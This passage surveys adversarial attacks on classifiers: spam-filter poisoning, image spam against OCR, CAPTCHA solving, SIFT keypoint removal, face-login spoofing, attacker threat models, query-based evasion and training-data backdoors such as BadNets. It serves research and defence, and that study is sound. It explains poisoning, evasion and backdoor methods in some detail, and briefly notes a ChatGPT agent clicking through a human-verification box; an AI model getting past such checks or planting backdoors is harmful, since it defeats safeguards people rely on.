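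Graham-Cumming tested the argument on POPFile and presented the results at MIT's 2004 Spam Conference. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two attacks. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04 per cent of the messages got through. In the second, each message also contained a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender detect when someone opens the message. He used this feedback to train a second Bayesian filter on the words in the messages that got through. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter.

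The second attack worked, but few spammers would send 10,000 messages to learn one recipient's vocabulary, and a mail program that doesn't load remote images stops the attack completely. Graham-Cumming was also attacking his own product. His demonstration showed that a learned filter leaks information about what it has learned, but not that anyone could make money from the attack.

Other tests from 2004 and 2005 gave mixed results. Greg Wittel and Felix Wu got spam past the SpamBayes filter by adding 100 random words, or only 50 common English ones, but neither method worked on another filter, CRM-114. Critics objected that their test messages had very little of the header information that real filters use. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek found that adding random or common words didn't get spam past a simple Bayesian filter, but adding words typical of legitimate email did. Retraining the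 filter stopped all of their attacks.

Meanwhile, real spammers kept adding random words. Zdziarski (2004), in *spam with anti-bayesian parts*, wrote that this still worked on badly written Bayesian filters and some rule-based ones. It backfired on more modern filters, which soon learned that the odd words appeared mostly in spam. Opinions also tended to follow commercial interests. Graham-Cumming noticed that two companies selling other kinds of filter said such attacks worked, while a company selling a Bayesian filter said they had little effect.

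### Corrupting what the filter learns

Attackers can also poison a filter that keeps learning from incoming mail. Henry Stern, Justin Mason and Michael Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train a filter, so that it began to associate ordinary words with spam. In two tests, the share of flagged messages that were actually spam fell from 84 to 67 per cent and from 94 to 84 per cent. Such an attack makes users lose legitimate mail, which might lead them to switch the filter off, but it does not directly produce sales.

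In 2006 Graham-Cumming tried a different method on a filter that retrained itself on every message, using its own decisions as labels. He sent it spam whose body was a single meaningless eight-letter word. Each new word added to the filter's total count of spam, which lowered the probability it calculated for every genuine spam word. With 100 such messages for every real spam, the detection rate fell from 99.80 to about 97 per cent. He needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spams delivered, or nearly 3,400 for each one. He concluded that poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable".

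Hand-written keyword rules do not have this weakness, because incoming mail does not change them. But there is little sign that spammers used these statistical methods at the time. In 2008, researchers showed that controlling 1 per cent of the training messages could make SpamBayes useless. Mason (2008) commented in *interesting paper* that this attack was very similar to the one from 2004 and that he had not seen spammers using it.

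Spammers did find an easier way to corrupt training data, by labeling it falsely. Webmail services learn from users' reports that a message is spam or "not spam". A spammer can open many accounts, send mail to them and mark it as legitimate. *Attacks against machine learning*, by Elie Bursztein of Google (2018), reports at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's filter this way between late November 2017 and early 2018. These attackers did not need to know how the filter weighed words, because the service let them label messages like any other user.

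### Image spam against hand-crafted readers

According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), in 2005 spammers also began putting their advertisements into attached pictures to get past filters that read text. Most mail programs displayed the picture automatically, so the recipient still saw the advertisement. The body of the e-mail often contained only harmless words meant to mislead a Bayesian filter.

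The method spread quickly. In *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006) found pictures in 4 per cent of the spam that reached their own mailboxes between October 2004 and August 2005, and in 25 per cent between April and August 2006. In *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection*, Wang, Josephson and colleagues (2007) report that image spam rose from 10 to 35 per cent of all spam during 2006.

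Fumera and colleagues proposed to run OCR on the pictures and pass the words to a learned text classifier. They used the commercial program ABBYY FineReader 7.0 and trained the classifier on spam and on legitimate mail from the energy company Enron. In one setting, with wrongly blocked mail limited to about 1 per cent, the classifier missed 36.9 per cent of the spam with pictures when given only the body and subject line. It missed 25.3 per cent when also given the words from the pictures, and 19.0 per cent when given only those words. The results were almost the same when a person typed out the words instead, so OCR errors hardly mattered. However, none of the legitimate messages contained a picture, so the test could not measure how often using OCR would cause harmless pictures to be blocked.

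Fumera and colleagues wrote that spammers were not yet distorting the text in these pictures, though they expected it to happen. Spammers had started by August 2006, when *Fighting image spam* (Edge, 2006) described their attempts to evade SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter. Its developers had added a plug-in that ran OCR and looked for forbidden words. Spammers misspelled the words inside the pictures, so the developers accepted approximate matches. Spammers then scattered light specks behind the text, and the developers of a plug-in called FuzzyOCR removed small specks before reading it. Edge inferred that spammers were testing their messages on SpamAssassin before sending them. Anyone could download the filter, so spammers could attack it with full knowledge of its code.

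GOCR, the main OCR program in these filters, was hand-crafted. Its documentation states that it has an "empirical procedure" for every character and uses no neural network. In *GOCR*, its author Schulenburg (2005) advertised that the program needed no training and warned that it worked only on clean black text on a white background. FuzzyOCR could also use Ocrad, which GNU's *Ocrad manual* (2024) describes as based on feature extraction. SpamAssassin's plain OCR plug-in could replace GOCR with Tesseract, which was then still a mixed component. FineReader is hard to classify because its code is closed.

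There is no clear sign that the part-learned reader did better or worse. In *Tesseract OCR*, a message to the SpamBayes developers, Hammond (2007) reported that Tesseract came very close to GOCR in quick experiments on image spam and that both were well ahead of Ocrad, but he gave no figures. In the thread *date for new release to handle image spam?* on a SpamBayes list, one user reported no noticeable fall in image spam after starting to use GOCR.

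Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007), in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, measured the effect of the distortions by taking 1,779 real spam messages and replacing the picture in each with an artificial one that imitated spammers' techniques. The first distortion gave the letters and the background random colours. The second moved letters up and down over a background of coloured shapes. The third drew short lines across the text in the background colour, which cut the letters into pieces. This is the same failure as the capital A with a cut apex, and spammers were exploiting it to sell shares and pills.

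Using GOCR to read the text, the plug-in recognised every clean picture. At the strongest level of distortion, which people could still read, it recognised none of the pictures with the first or third distortion and about 66 per cent of those with the second. Its performance fell quickly as the random colours increased, but with the cut letters it held up until about 80 per cent of full strength and then collapsed. Finding these distortions required no gradient calculations, and they worked against GOCR even though it had not learned from examples.

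The whole filter was much harder to evade than its OCR component. SpamAssassin applies many rules, adds up their scores and marks a message as spam if the total passes a threshold, normally 5. The OCR plug-in contributed 3 points if it found a forbidden word. When the plug-in failed completely but all the other rules were on, the filter still caught between 75 and 90 per cent of the messages, because those rules flagged the sender, the headers or the network the messages came from.

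Biggio and colleagues also tested the original pictures that spammers had sent, from a slightly larger set of messages. The plug-in recognised only about 25 per cent of them. The complete filter caught 80.8 per cent of the messages without OCR and 86.8 per cent with it. With only local rules, and neither the text classifier nor the network checks, the filter caught 31.6 per cent without OCR and 41.3 per cent with it. The spammers had weakened the vision component so much that it added little to a well-configured filter, although that filter still caught most of their messages.

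GOCR was not very accurate even on ordinary pages, so its accuracy cannot explain why people attacked it. As the incentive account predicts, the attackers were people who stood to gain, and they attacked GOCR because it kept them from reaching their customers. They were already doing so months before researchers published measurements of the distortions.

In a comment on Edge's article, the developer of FuzzyOCR observed that an advertisement has to look appealing, so a spammer can't distort it without losing customers. Fumera and colleagues expected distortion to be least useful in phishing, because the message has to look as if it came from a real bank. The FuzzyOCR developer also said that his team tried to keep the plug-in's internal details secret, but admitted that this would not work forever.

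Researchers then stopped trying to read the distorted text. An article for the International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR) proposed detecting the noise itself, since an honest sender has little reason to add it. Biggio and Roli report that defenders later trained classifiers on simple visual properties of the pictures. Defenders therefore responded to the failure of a hand-crafted reader by building a learned component with a different task. Image spam declined after 2007, but it is unclear how much of the decline was due to better filters and how much to the cost of sending large files. FuzzyOCR's developers had stopped maintaining it by June 2009.

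### CAPTCHAs

The noise that spammers added looked much like the noise in a CAPTCHA, a puzzle in which a visitor must type distorted letters before opening an account. With a CAPTCHA, though, the defender distorts the text and the attacker needs an OCR program that can read it. Better OCR therefore helps spam filters, but it also helps spammers who want thousands of free e-mail accounts. Defenders can also distort a CAPTCHA more than spammers can distort an advertisement, because a CAPTCHA doesn't have to persuade anyone to buy something.

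Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik attacked two early CAPTCHA designs in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (2003). EZ-Gimpy, which Yahoo was using, showed one distorted English word on a cluttered background. The harder Gimpy showed several overlapping words and required the user to type three of them. Their program compared outlines using a hand-crafted measure called shape context, which records where the other points on an outline lie relative to a given point. It read EZ-Gimpy correctly 92 per cent of the time and found three words in Gimpy 33 per cent of the time. Even the lower rate would defeat the purpose of the test, since a program that fails can request another puzzle.

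Learned readers soon did better on single letters. Kumar Chellapilla, Kevin Larson, Patrice Simard and Mary Czerwinski of Microsoft gave people and convolutional networks the same distorted characters, one at a time (*Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition in Reading based Human Interaction Proofs*, 2005). The networks matched or beat people under all the distortions and clutter then in common use. Computers still had difficulty working out where one letter ended and the next began, as they had with handwritten cheques, so designers started to crowd the letters together.

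Mori, Malik and the Microsoft team were researchers, but other attackers wanted the accounts that CAPTCHAs protected, and many of them did not use OCR at all. Marti Motoyama, Kirill Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied services that sold solutions typed by low-paid workers, at prices as low as about one dollar per thousand. At that price, an attacker could profit only from accounts worth more than a tenth of a cent, but even a distortion that defeated every program gave those accounts little protection.

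Reading distorted text no longer separates people from computers. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Andrew Searles and colleagues (2023) measured human accuracy of 50 to 84 per cent on such puzzles, compared with 99.8 per cent for a published automatic attack. Computers can also solve puzzles that ask for pictures of objects such as traffic lights or bicycles. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Andreas Plesner, Tobias Vontobel and Roger Wattenhofer (2024) used a learned object recogniser to solve all of the picture puzzles in their tests of Google's service. They found that the service relied heavily on cookies and browsing history to decide who was human. By July 2025, as Ars Technica reported, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, while doing an ordinary task for a user, could click through a box that asked it to confirm it was human.

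### Attacks on SIFT

Between 2009 and 2012, researchers attacked SIFT, Lowe's hand-crafted local feature. Copyright owners can use SIFT to find pirated copies of a picture, and investigators can use it to find copy-move forgeries, in which someone pastes a copy of one part of a photograph elsewhere in the same photograph. If several keypoints in one region match keypoints in a separate region, one region is probably a copy of the other. A pirate or forger would therefore want to prevent SIFT from producing matches.

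Chao-Yung Hsu, Chun-Shien Lu and Soo-Chang Pei (2009), in *Secure and Robust SIFT*, showed how to remove keypoints. One method, now called the collage attack, replaces the small patch around a keypoint with a similar-looking patch that has no keypoint. Thanh-Toan Do, Ewa Kijak and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding the Security and Robustness of SIFT*, tried such attacks on a working search system with a large collection of pictures and found that the attacks could not break it. Such a system can recognise a picture from the keypoints that remain, and an attack may create new ones. Do and colleagues later developed stronger attacks.

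One of these attacks, removal with minimum distortion, turns SIFT's own contrast rule against it. SIFT drops a candidate keypoint if the difference D between two blurred versions of the picture is too weak at that point. The attacker looks for the smallest change ε to the surrounding pixels that moves D by a chosen amount δ:

ε* = the ε that minimises ‖ε‖², subject to D′ = D + δ

D′ is the value after the change, and the attacker chooses δ to bring it close enough to zero to fail the test. Blurring and subtracting are both linear operations, so D at a fixed point is a weighted sum of the pixels. If w is the list of weights, the attacker can calculate the answer, ε* = δ · w / ‖w‖², without searching for it.

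This complicates the contrast between hand-crafted features that give an attacker no direction and learned ones that do. Unlike a count of holes, SIFT's difference of blurs has a useful gradient, which anyone can derive from the published description. The attack also has the same form as many later attacks on neural networks, which look for the smallest change that crosses a boundary. Such an attack requires a quantity that changes smoothly with the pixels and an attacker who knows the formula, whether or not the quantity was learned.

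*Counter-Forensics of SIFT algorithm by means of keypoint classification* (Amerini, Barni and colleagues, 2012) combined the methods. Its program sorts keypoints by the kind of patch around them, such as smooth sky, the edge of a building or noisy foliage. It first blurs all the patches slightly. It then applies the collage attack to any keypoints left in smooth or noisy patches and the minimum distortion attack to those near edges, and repeats the process as new keypoints appear.

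The combined attack removed at least 95 per cent of the keypoints in 14 of 15 pictures, and minimum distortion alone did so in all 15. The collage attack succeeded on 3 pictures and blurring on none. The combined attack did far less visible damage than minimum distortion alone. In the altered patches, its typical error was about 2 brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255, against about 12 for minimum distortion (both converted from the average signal-to-noise figures that Amerini and colleagues give). These results cover only the finest scale at which SIFT looks for keypoints, where it finds most of them.

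A forger needs much less than this, because breaking a match requires removing only one of its two keypoints. Amerini and colleagues made ten copy-move forgeries with between 12 and 195 matches each, and the combined attack removed every match in all ten. None of the three simpler methods removed every match in more than four of the forgeries, even after up to 1,000 rounds.

The attack did not always carry over to other versions of SIFT. Amerini and colleagues removed keypoints using one version, VLFeat, and then examined the same pictures with three others. Two of them lost 75 and 87 per cent of their keypoints on average. The third, by Rob Hess, lost only 2.5 per cent, because it had found mostly different keypoints. When the attack also targeted Hess's version, its loss rose to 79 per cent. Small choices by the programmers had given some protection, but very little once an attacker knew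 which version was in use.

Removing keypoints also leaves evidence, because a detailed part of a photograph with no keypoints looks suspicious, and investigators developed detectors for such gaps. In response, Caldelli, Amerini and Costanzo (2015), in *SIFT Match Removal and Keypoint Preservation Through Dominant Orientation Shift*, kept the keypoints but changed their direction. SIFT gives each keypoint a direction to treat as "up", measured in steps of 10 degrees. Their program swaps the patch around a keypoint for a similar one whose main direction differs by about 10 degrees, which changes the whole description. In ten forgeries, an average of about 82 per cent of the keypoints survived, but only 5.5 per cent of the matches did. Six forgeries had no matches left, though two still had six each, which could be enough for detection.

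In these attacks, researchers targeted programs that they ran themselves. Amerini and colleagues justified the work by the use of SIFT in copyright and forensic systems, where a successful attacker would have something to gain. That motive is plausible, but it isn't evidence that pirates or forgers were at work, whereas the spam in people's mailboxes was evidence of real spammers.

### Photographs and make-up

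By 2009 some laptops let their owners log in by looking at the camera. That February, Nguyen Minh Duc and Bui Quang Minh, researchers from Hanoi, gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference called *Your Face Is NOT Your Password*. They showed that they could get past the face login on Lenovo, Asus and Toshiba laptops with a photograph of the owner. They also edited photographs to vary the lighting and the angle until the software accepted one. Showing a camera a picture in place of a live person is a presentation attack, and the attacker doesn't need to know how the software compares faces.

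The demonstration gives little evidence about whether hand-crafted or learned face matchers are weaker. The photograph showed the owner, so a matcher that accepted it had identified the right person, and a more accurate matcher would accept a good photograph more reliably. The laptops lacked a dependable test that the face in front of the camera was alive, which is a separate component from the matcher. The demonstration fits the incentive account only in that face recognition had come to guard something people might want. The people who broke it wanted the manufacturers to withdraw it, and criminals used false faces later, against systems that guarded money.

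The artist Adam Harvey instead wanted to help people avoid face detection in public. In 2010, as a student at New York University, he began CV Dazzle, a set of make-up and hair designs aimed at the Viola–Jones detector, another mixed component. The name comes from the bold patterns that navies painted on ships in the First World War.

Harvey worked out the pattern of light and dark areas the detector used to find faces, and reversed it. He painted dark shapes on light cheeks, hung hair over the bridge of the nose and made the two halves of the face look different. Because the detector works in stages, a design that spoils a few early comparisons can hide the whole face. If no face is detected, any later recognition component has nothing to compare.

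These are very large changes to an image by most measures, and they make the wearer easier for people to notice. The original designs were also made for one detector, Viola–Jones, and Harvey has since cautioned against expecting them to work on the deep networks that replaced it.

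## The threat model that follows from learning from labelled examples, from 2004

From 2004, researchers began to work out in general what an attacker can do to a component that learns from labelled examples. Spammers, by contrast, found out by trial what one filter would miss, and Adam Harvey studied a single face detector. The researchers developed a threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. They developed it for spam filters and for intrusion detectors, which monitor a computer network for break-ins. It also applies to vision, because most of it depends on how people build and use a component rather than on whether the inputs are words or pixels.

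### Where an attacker can interfere

To build a learned face matcher that controls an office door, developers collect photographs, label each one with a person's name and train a network on them. The installed network outputs "match" or "no match" all day, and the developers occasionally retrain it on newer photographs. The table compares this matcher with a hand-crafted one, such as Kanade's program, which uses 16 measurements.

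| Step | What an attacker can do to a learned matcher | What an attacker can do to a hand-crafted matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting images | Add or alter photographs | Mislead the engineer who studies photographs while writing the rules |
| Labelling | Attach wrong names | Falsify the labels of test photographs, but no others exist |
| Training | Tamper with the training program, or with a ready-made model that the builders start from | Tamper with the code, where a reader may notice it |
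| Use | Show the camera an altered face, or steal the parameters | Show the camera an altered face, or steal the code |
| Answering queries | Find errors, copy the model, or learn about people on file or in the training data | Find errors, copy the rules, or learn about people on file |
| Retraining | Supply photographs that shift later decisions | Influence engineers, who decide on each revision themselves |

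The main difference lies in the steps that involve training data, where an outsider can change the learned matcher's behaviour without touching its code.

Components that combine hand-crafted features with a learned classifier fall in between. An attacker can poison the classifier in a pedestrian detector that uses HOG, but a poisoned picture affects it only through the edge counts that the engineers chose. According to *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), a learner that relies more on prior knowledge gives an attacker less room to manipulate it, but also adapts less well to honest data. At the extreme, a purely hand-written rule relies only on prior knowledge. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) later described adaptability itself as a vulnerability.

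### A game between a classifier and an adversary

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated evasion as a game between a classifier, which tries to tell malicious inputs from innocent ones, and an adversary, which can change the malicious inputs but not the innocent ones. Some learning methods already allowed for data that drift over time. In this game, however, the data change because of the classifier, so a better classifier can cause the change that defeats it.

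Every change costs the adversary something. If G is the gain from getting one malicious input accepted and W(x, x′) is the cost of the changes, the adversary makes them only when

W(x, x′) < G

This is the limit that the developer of FuzzyOCR saw in image spam, where too much distortion costs the spammer customers.

Dalvi and colleagues analysed the game for the simple Bayesian spam filter, using the logarithms of the word odds, which add up to a score for the message. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score below the filter's threshold. Suppose a message is 5 points over, and adding each of the best available words lowers the score by 1.5 points at a cost of 1. Four words are enough, and their total cost of 4 is well below G if G is 20.

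To counter the adversary, the classifier identifies which original spam messages the adversary would have turned into the received message. It then counts the probability of those originals as evidence of spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both strategies on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages before any attack. When the adversary could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while a filter that anticipated the attack missed 93. When the adversary could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the one that anticipated the attack missed 164.

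The prepared filter had a large advantage in these tests because it was given the adversary's exact costs, while the adversary assumed it still faced the ordinary filter. When the two sides played repeated rounds in which the adversary could add words, they never settled on stable strategies. The added words became common in spam, so the retrained filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. The adversary then dropped them, and after the next retraining they worked again.

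An adversary can play this game against hand-written rules too. Cutting through the apex of an A, for example, is an easy change that crosses a decision boundary. But a learned classifier can recompute its decisions automatically in response, while an engineer has to revise hand-written rules. Dalvi and colleagues wanted to replace this repeated manual work, and they hoped to extend their method to other fields, including face recognition.

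### How many queries it takes to find a way through

Real attackers rarely know a classifier's internal scores. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, therefore asked how cheaply an attacker could evade a classifier by submitting inputs and seeing which ones it blocked. The attacker starts with one blocked input, one accepted input and an ideal input x⁰, such as the spam message that would sell the most. The cost of using a different input x is

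a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ · |xᵢ − xᵢ⁰|

where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest a(x) among all the inputs that the classifier accepts. It measures how far the attacker has to compromise, and the number of queries measures the work of finding that compromise.

Lowd and Meek mainly studied linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and block the input if the sum exceeds a threshold. If the features can take any value, the attacker can recover the weights as follows:

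1. Change the blocked input towards the accepted one, one feature at a time, until the answer changes.
2. Halve the last change repeatedly to find a point very close to the boundary, then step a known distance away from it.
3. From there, move each feature separately and record how far it has to go before the answer changes. A short distance means a large weight.

The best evasion then changes only the feature with the most weight relative to the penalty for changing it. For an image, the attacker would usually have to change several pixels, because no pixel can be brighter than white. Each query halves the range in which a weight could lie, so ten queries narrow it to about one part in a thousand. At that precision, an attacker would need roughly 10,000 queries to find the weights of a linear classifier that takes 1,024 pixels as input.

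Spam filters usually record only whether a word is present, which makes it much harder to recover the weights. Even without the weights, an attacker can find a small set of changes that gets a spam message past the filter. Lowd and Meek's method starts with the changes that would turn the spam into an accepted message. It drops changes one by one, or replaces two with one, as long as the filter still accepts the result. If all changes count equally, the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

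In tests on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, the results were better than that guarantee. Over half of the messages needed at most 17 per cent more word changes than the minimum, and none needed more than 50 per cent extra. With a list of 1,000 common words, the attacker typically had to change 34 words and send about 25,000 queries to get past a simple Bayesian filter. Getting past a maximum entropy filter, which is also linear, typically took 12 word changes and about 10,000 queries. This filter gave large weights to more of the words, so each change had a larger effect on its score. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a starting point, which made up 16 per cent of all runs against the Bayesian filter and 28 per cent against the maximum entropy filter.

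Lowd and Meek also analysed rules that a person might write. If a rule requires several yes-or-no conditions to hold together, an attacker who has an input that satisfies it can recover the rule exactly by reversing each feature in turn, using one query per feature. The hand-crafted reader's rule for the letter A has this form. If the rule checked 20 such features, an attacker could recover it in 20 queries, provided that they could change each feature separately, which is not always possible with ink. But some logical rules are very hard to evade with the smallest possible change to the input. If a rule accepts only two particular inputs and the attacker knows one of them, finding the other may mean trying almost every possibility.

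The number of queries an attacker needs therefore depends on the form of the decision rule, and a short hand-written rule can be easier to recover than a learned one with thousands of weights. These results do not cover deep networks, whose decision boundaries are far more complicated.

Lowd and Meek also wrote that wider deployment of classifiers increases the incentive to defeat them, and gave spammers as their evidence. The spam filters they described already had real opponents, as would be expected if incentives drive attacks.

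### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

Barreno and colleagues classified attacks along three axes, which they illustrated with an intrusion detector.

Influence describes what the attacker can change. A causative attack, such as poisoning, alters the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for weaknesses in the finished component, as most evasion attacks do.

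The second axis, security violation, separates integrity attacks from availability attacks. An integrity attack gets something harmful accepted, such as a stranger at the office door. An availability attack causes so many errors that the component becomes useless. If the matcher keeps rejecting employees, the company may switch it off, which also helps the stranger.

Attacks vary in specificity, from targeted to indiscriminate. An intruder may need to pass as the finance director, or may only need to pass as anyone on the staff. The second goal is easier because any one of many possible errors will do. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues demonstrated a targeted availability attack, which stopped a victim from receiving particular legitimate messages. The 2008 attack that made SpamBayes useless, from the same paper, was indiscriminate.

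Later classifications added privacy as a third kind of violation, in which the attacker extracts confidential information. Biggio and Roli also distinguish attackers who need a particular wrong answer from those who will accept any. A person hiding from a watch list needs only to be unrecognised, while an impostor needs the matcher to return one particular name.

In an October 2025 conference talk, Biggio still classified attacks by the same three goals and by whether the attacker controls training or test data. His scheme includes "sponge" attacks, which affect availability, and poisoning that makes a model leak more private information later. NIST's 2025 taxonomy, AI 100-2, uses the same three goals and adds misuse for systems that generate text or images. The 2006 categories are therefore still in use, with additions.

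An attacker may know the training data, the features, the learning method or the fitted parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. A gray-box attacker typically knows the features and the kind of learning method, but has to collect similar data and train a substitute model. A black-box attacker relies on queries or guesses.

Biggio and Roli argue that no attacker starts with zero knowledge, since anyone can tell what a system is for. With a deep network for images, the attacker also knows the input features, because they are the pixels. Someone attacking a hand-crafted reader has to discover whether it counts holes, strokes or edge directions before knowing what to change. This gives hand-crafted components some protection while their design stays secret, but GOCR and SIFT were public and so didn't have it.

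An attack made with too little knowledge can make a component look safer than it is. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested two detectors of malicious PDF files. According to Biggio's talk, their attack succeeded 50 per cent of the time against a linear classifier, but even their most aggressive attempt evaded a nonlinear one for only 0.025 per cent of the files. They took this as a sign that the nonlinear classifier was robust. But the attack suited linear classifiers, and later attacks designed for nonlinear ones also worked on detectors of this kind.

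Biggio and Roli conclude that a fair comparison needs the same assumptions about the attacker for every system. They also recommend measuring accuracy as the attack grows stronger, for example by allowing larger changes to an image. The classifier that is most accurate on unaltered inputs can become less accurate than another under a stronger attack. The same method could compare a hand-crafted component with a learned one, if each is tested against an attack designed for it.

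### A limit on malicious training errors

Years before the work on spam, Kearns and Li proved a limit on how much poisoned data any learner can tolerate, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993). In their model, each time the learner requests a labelled example, an adversary chooses the example with probability β, and otherwise the learner receives a genuine one. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows both the correct rule and the internal state of the learning program.

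Let ε be the error rate that the learner must stay below on each class. Kearns and Li proved that learning is possible in general only if

β < ε/(1 + ε)

For ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1 per cent. A learner that must be right more than 90 per cent of the time can therefore tolerate malicious examples only if they make up fewer than one in eleven of the examples it sees.

The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner. Suppose the learner has to tell A from H and sees four shapes: a clear A, a clear H and two odd shapes, u and w. In the first situation, u is an A and w is an H, and in the second they are swapped. In both, each odd shape makes up 10 per cent of the honest examples of its letter.

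If u is really the A, 100 correctly labelled examples of A contain 90 clear ones and 10 of shape u. The adversary adds 10 of shape w and labels them A. If w is really the A, the correctly labelled examples include 10 of w instead, and the adversary adds 10 of u. Either way, the learner sees 90 clear A's, 10 of u and 10 of w, all labelled A. The adversary does the same with the H's, so the learner can only guess which odd shape belongs to which letter. If it guesses wrong, it misreads 10 per cent of both letters.

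The adversary supplied 10 of the 110 examples, which is one in eleven. In general, the two situations become identical when the false examples are as common as the honest odd ones:

β = (1 − β) · ε, which gives β = ε/(1 + ε)

More data or a faster computer would not help, because both situations produce the same proportions however many examples the learner requests. The proof applies to any set of possible rules that contains two rules related in this way. Kearns and Li call such a set "distinct", and most useful sets of rules meet this condition.

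Random labelling mistakes are much less harmful than ones an attacker chooses. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains that many efficient learning methods can be modified to reach any desired accuracy when labels are flipped at random, as long as the rate stays clearly below one half. Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, but an attacker can make every error push the model towards the same confusion. So an error rate that does little harm when careless workers label photographs can be serious when an attacker chooses which labels to change.

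The theorem describes the worst case over all possible sources of data, so it does not mean that a particular digit reader will fail at 9.1 per cent. Kearns and Li also showed that a learner can succeed if β is below ε/4, which is 2.5 per cent for ε = 0.1. The learner needs enough examples and a rule that fits as many of them as possible, though finding that rule may take an impractical amount of computation. A hand-written rule has no such limit because it uses no training examples, but nothing guarantees its accuracy.

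### How a few false examples move a boundary

To see how poisoning works, suppose that a component measures one number for each image and uses it to choose between class A and class B. It has 100 examples of A, averaging 0, and 100 of B, averaging 10. It places the boundary halfway between the averages, at 5, so it assigns an input of 6 to B.

An attacker adds ten false examples with the value 50, all labelled A. The new average for A is

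(100 × 0 + 10 × 50)/110 ≈ 4.55

The boundary moves to (4.55 + 10)/2 ≈ 7.27, so the component now assigns the input of 6 to A. The attacker changed neither that input nor the program, and the false examples make up less than 5 per cent of the training set.

The damage depends on how many real inputs lie between the old and new boundaries. If the values of B follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the share of B inputs that the component misclassifies rises from 0.6 to 8.6 per cent.

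Averages are especially easy to manipulate, because the effect of a false example grows with its distance from the others. If the component used the median of each class instead, and A had the same spread as B, the boundary would move only to about 5.14 and the input of 6 would stay in B. The builders could also discard extreme examples, since a value of 50 is easy to notice when everything else is close to 0 or 10.

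A patient attacker can get around such a check. Barreno and colleagues analysed a detector that accepts everything within a fixed distance of the average of its training data. It retrains only on inputs it has already accepted, so it would ignore an example as extreme as 50. The attacker instead submits inputs just inside the edge of the accepted region, on the side nearest the target. Retraining moves the centre slightly towards these inputs, and the edge moves outwards with it. The attacker repeats this until the region includes the target.

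Let D be the distance that the centre has to move, measured in multiples of R, and T the number of rounds of training. If the detector starts without honest data, the number M of attack inputs must satisfy

M ≥ ((T − 1)/(T − D))^(T − 1)

To move the centre by three times R, an attacker needs at least 27 inputs over four rounds, but only about 10 over ten rounds. Spreading the attack out may also make it harder to notice, because each step is small.

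Honest data make the attack much more expensive. If the detector starts with N honest examples, the bound becomes

M ≥ N · (e^D − 1)

With 100 legitimate examples, moving the centre by R takes at least 172 attack inputs, and moving it by three times R takes about 1,909. If new legitimate inputs arrived between rounds, the attacker would need more. A face lock that averaged each accepted photograph into its record of the owner would have a similar weakness, because someone who looked a little like the owner could gradually shift the record.

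More complex classifiers need more carefully chosen examples. A support vector machine (SVM), the kind of classifier that Dalal and Triggs combined with HOG, chooses the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples of each class. A few examples near the boundary therefore largely determine where it goes. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which Biggio and colleagues published in 2012, extended poisoning to these classifiers, after earlier work on simple anomaly detectors. The attacker's problem is to choose a false example z with a wrong label so that

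z* = the z that maximises the error of the classifier trained on the honest data plus z

Each candidate z changes the training data and therefore the classifier, so the attacker has to predict the result of retraining. Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the learning method and the training data. They acknowledged that knowing the training data was generally unrealistic, but argued that an attacker could use a substitute set from the same source.

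An attacker can gain more from access to the training data than from knowing the classifier, as spammers did when they mislabelled their own messages on Gmail.

### Backdoors

The poisoned examples described so far make a component worse on ordinary inputs, so its owner may notice. A backdoor avoids this because it causes errors only on inputs that contain a trigger the attacker chose.

An attacker could add photographs of many different people to a face matcher's training set, with everyone wearing the same unusual glasses and every photograph labelled with one employee's name. Training reduces the average loss, and the easiest way to fit these examples is to associate the glasses with that name. Anyone who later wears such glasses may pass as the employee. Chen and colleagues demonstrated a face-recognition backdoor of this kind in 2017.

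A normal accuracy test would probably miss the backdoor. If none of the test photographs shows the glasses, a matcher with the backdoor can score as well as one without it. The Kearns–Li limit doesn't rule out the backdoor either, because it concerns errors on the honest source of data, where the trigger may never appear. A component can therefore meet its target for average error and still fail almost every time an attacker uses the trigger.

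An attacker can also plant a backdoor without access to the victim's data. Training a large network is expensive, so many builders download one that someone else has trained and adjust it to their own task. Biggio and Roli describe attackers who publish a corrupted network in the hope that others will build it into their products. They reproduce an example from *BadNets* (2017), in which the network classifies a stop sign with a trigger on it as a speed-limit sign.

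A programmer could hide a similar instruction in a hand-crafted matcher, but a careful reviewer could find it in the code. In a network, the connection between the glasses and the name is spread over parameters the network also uses for ordinary recognition, so the fault is harder to find and repair.

Large training sets make poisoning harder to rule out. At one second each, a person would need more than three years without a break to look at the 100 million photographs used to train FaceNet. Many later image collections consist of web addresses and captions, and each model builder downloads the pictures separately. Someone who gains control of one of those addresses can replace the picture after the collectors have chosen it. Carlini and colleagues examined the poisoning of such collections in 2023.

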